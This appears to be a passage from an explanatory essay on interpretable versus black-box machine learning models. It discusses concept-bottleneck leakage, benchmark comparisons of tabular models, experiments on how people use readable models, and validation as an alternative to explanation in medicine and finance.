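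*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow 80% accuracy and the model reaches 88%, the extra 8 points come from information the user can't see. Newer designs may avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of it in its own model, but strong leakage in an earlier one, LF-CBM.

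*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the information gets through some other way. The paper shows that users can still correct a leaky model's concepts effectively if its developers train it for that. This is a good argument for allowing leakage to improve accuracy, but a radiologist who uses a leaky model can't assume that the ten concepts account for the grade.

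Even without leakage, the first stage is a neural network that nobody can read. It might detect "bone spur" partly from a hospital's marker, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that skewed validation data can hide such a shortcut.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

DARPA illustrated its call for proposals with a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the least explainable. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on any data. She argues that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. D'Amour's 50 image networks with nearly identical scores support the claim that many models can fit equally well, but all 50 were equally unreadable. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether the set also includes a simple model.

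Experiments on tables of meaningful features partly support her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". In the heart attack study, all ten models had an AUC between 0.8395 and 0.8440 after the researchers removed two misleading features. The EBM had an AUC of 0.8430 and processed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the most accurate model took 19 minutes.

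Black-box models for tables have since improved. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, large networks that developers train on many tables and that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the October 2026 standings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that uses chess-style ratings. The table shows the best version of each model.

| Model | Readable? | Rating | Average amount by which the best model's error is lower |
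|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 988 | 34% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 21% |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | No | 1,410 | 17% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | No | 1,859 | 8% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4% |

According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model with a 400-point lead should win 91% of the time. By the same formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on 98%. The last column shows how large the differences are. Where an EBM has an error of 0.10, the best model would typically have an error of about 0.08.

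LightGBM ranked third in the original *TabArena* (2025) paper, but by October 2026 it was 25th of 99. Rudin's claim that algorithms differ little on this kind of data was more accurate in 2018 than it is now, although the gap on a particular task can still be negligible. The heart attack study doesn't settle the matter, because its two foundation models were older.

Some foundation models can be made partly readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that computes each prediction as a weighted average of the outcomes of known cases, and loses no more than 0.2% in accuracy against a comparable model. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most, but not why the network scored them as similar to the applicant.

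Readable models also differ in accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short equations generally did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. A bank that tries one readable model and finds it inaccurate therefore hasn't shown that it needs a black box. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

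Image models designed to be readable are only partly so. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. They are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can check the comparisons but can't read the network that determines what counts as similar. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models that get their concepts without human labels still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. No language model whose calculations a person could follow answers open questions as well as current chatbots. Rudin writes that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but the problems she lists come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data are often tables.

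### What people do with a clear model

A readable model helps an operator only if she makes better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple sum that added, for example, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

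People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's numbers stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't, even though they could have used the $350,000 per bathroom shown on the screen to find the mistake. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

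Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the clear model did not make them worse at correcting the price. In the fourth, a message warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The clear model again made people worse at correcting the price when they did not get the message, but there was no significant difference when they did.

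The participants were not estate agents, and they had only a few minutes' practice with the model. An operator who uses the same point score every day might learn its weaknesses. The experiments still show that a readable model can help a reviewer more than it helps an operator. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the model's numbers and could tell where it would fail.

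### Testing without explaining

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a model works than about how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They use both because studies have shown that the drugs help. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current methods can't reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation instead.

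Validation has to continue after a hospital starts using a model, because patients, scanners and the model itself can change. Suppose a model was right 93% of the time in testing but only 90% of the time this month. If the hospital has confirmed diagnoses for 1,000 patients, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. With only 100 patients, a result that low would occur by chance about one month in six. Monitoring therefore works best where there are many cases and the correct answers are soon known.

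The main objection is that validation misses any flaw that the training and test data share. In the heart attack study, the two misleading features were a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both often result from the same illness as the heart attack, so they help a model recognise people doctors have already diagnosed, which is useless for screening. These features raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. An ordinary test couldn't reveal the problem because the people in it had answered the same survey.

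Readability alone didn't prevent this, since the features inflated the EBM's score as much as the other models' scores. Bin Tareaf and colleagues addressed the problem by checking whether each feature could be a consequence of the disease. This check requires only a list of the model's inputs, so it also works for models that people can't read. The asthma pattern would have passed it because asthma is a sensible input, and only a readable model exposed that pattern.

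The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial gives the treatment to randomly chosen patients and measures what happens to them, while most validation compares a model's output with old labels. Researchers found the pneumonia model's asthma flaw by reading the model, without harming anyone. A trial in which some hospitals followed the model and others didn't could also have exposed the flaw, but only after patients with asthma had gone home and become sicker.

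### Matching the approach to the decision

Readable models suit decisions that rest on a few meaningful facts and that people have a right to contest, such as loans and bail. Predictions in these cases are also harder to check. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, nobody learns whether he would have been arrested after release. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so a court or bank would at least know how much accuracy it gains by giving up readability.

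Validation and monitoring suit the clinician's X-ray model because no fully readable model can do the same task, and later tests often show whether the patient had pneumonia. Post hoc explanations are still useful to the model's developers, who can test what the explanations suggest. For a drone that navigates by camera, it also makes sense to rely on validation and monitoring, with simulated missions instead of later medical tests, and to leave post hoc explanations to the developers.

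The choice between a black box and a readable model is hardest for decisions based on tables of medical measurements. Suppose a black box would miss 20 of 1,000 heart attacks and a readable model would miss 25. The readable model would be the better choice only if doctors caught at least five more of its mistakes than of the black box's. The apartment experiments give no reason to assume that they would, so a hospital would have to test both models with its own doctors.
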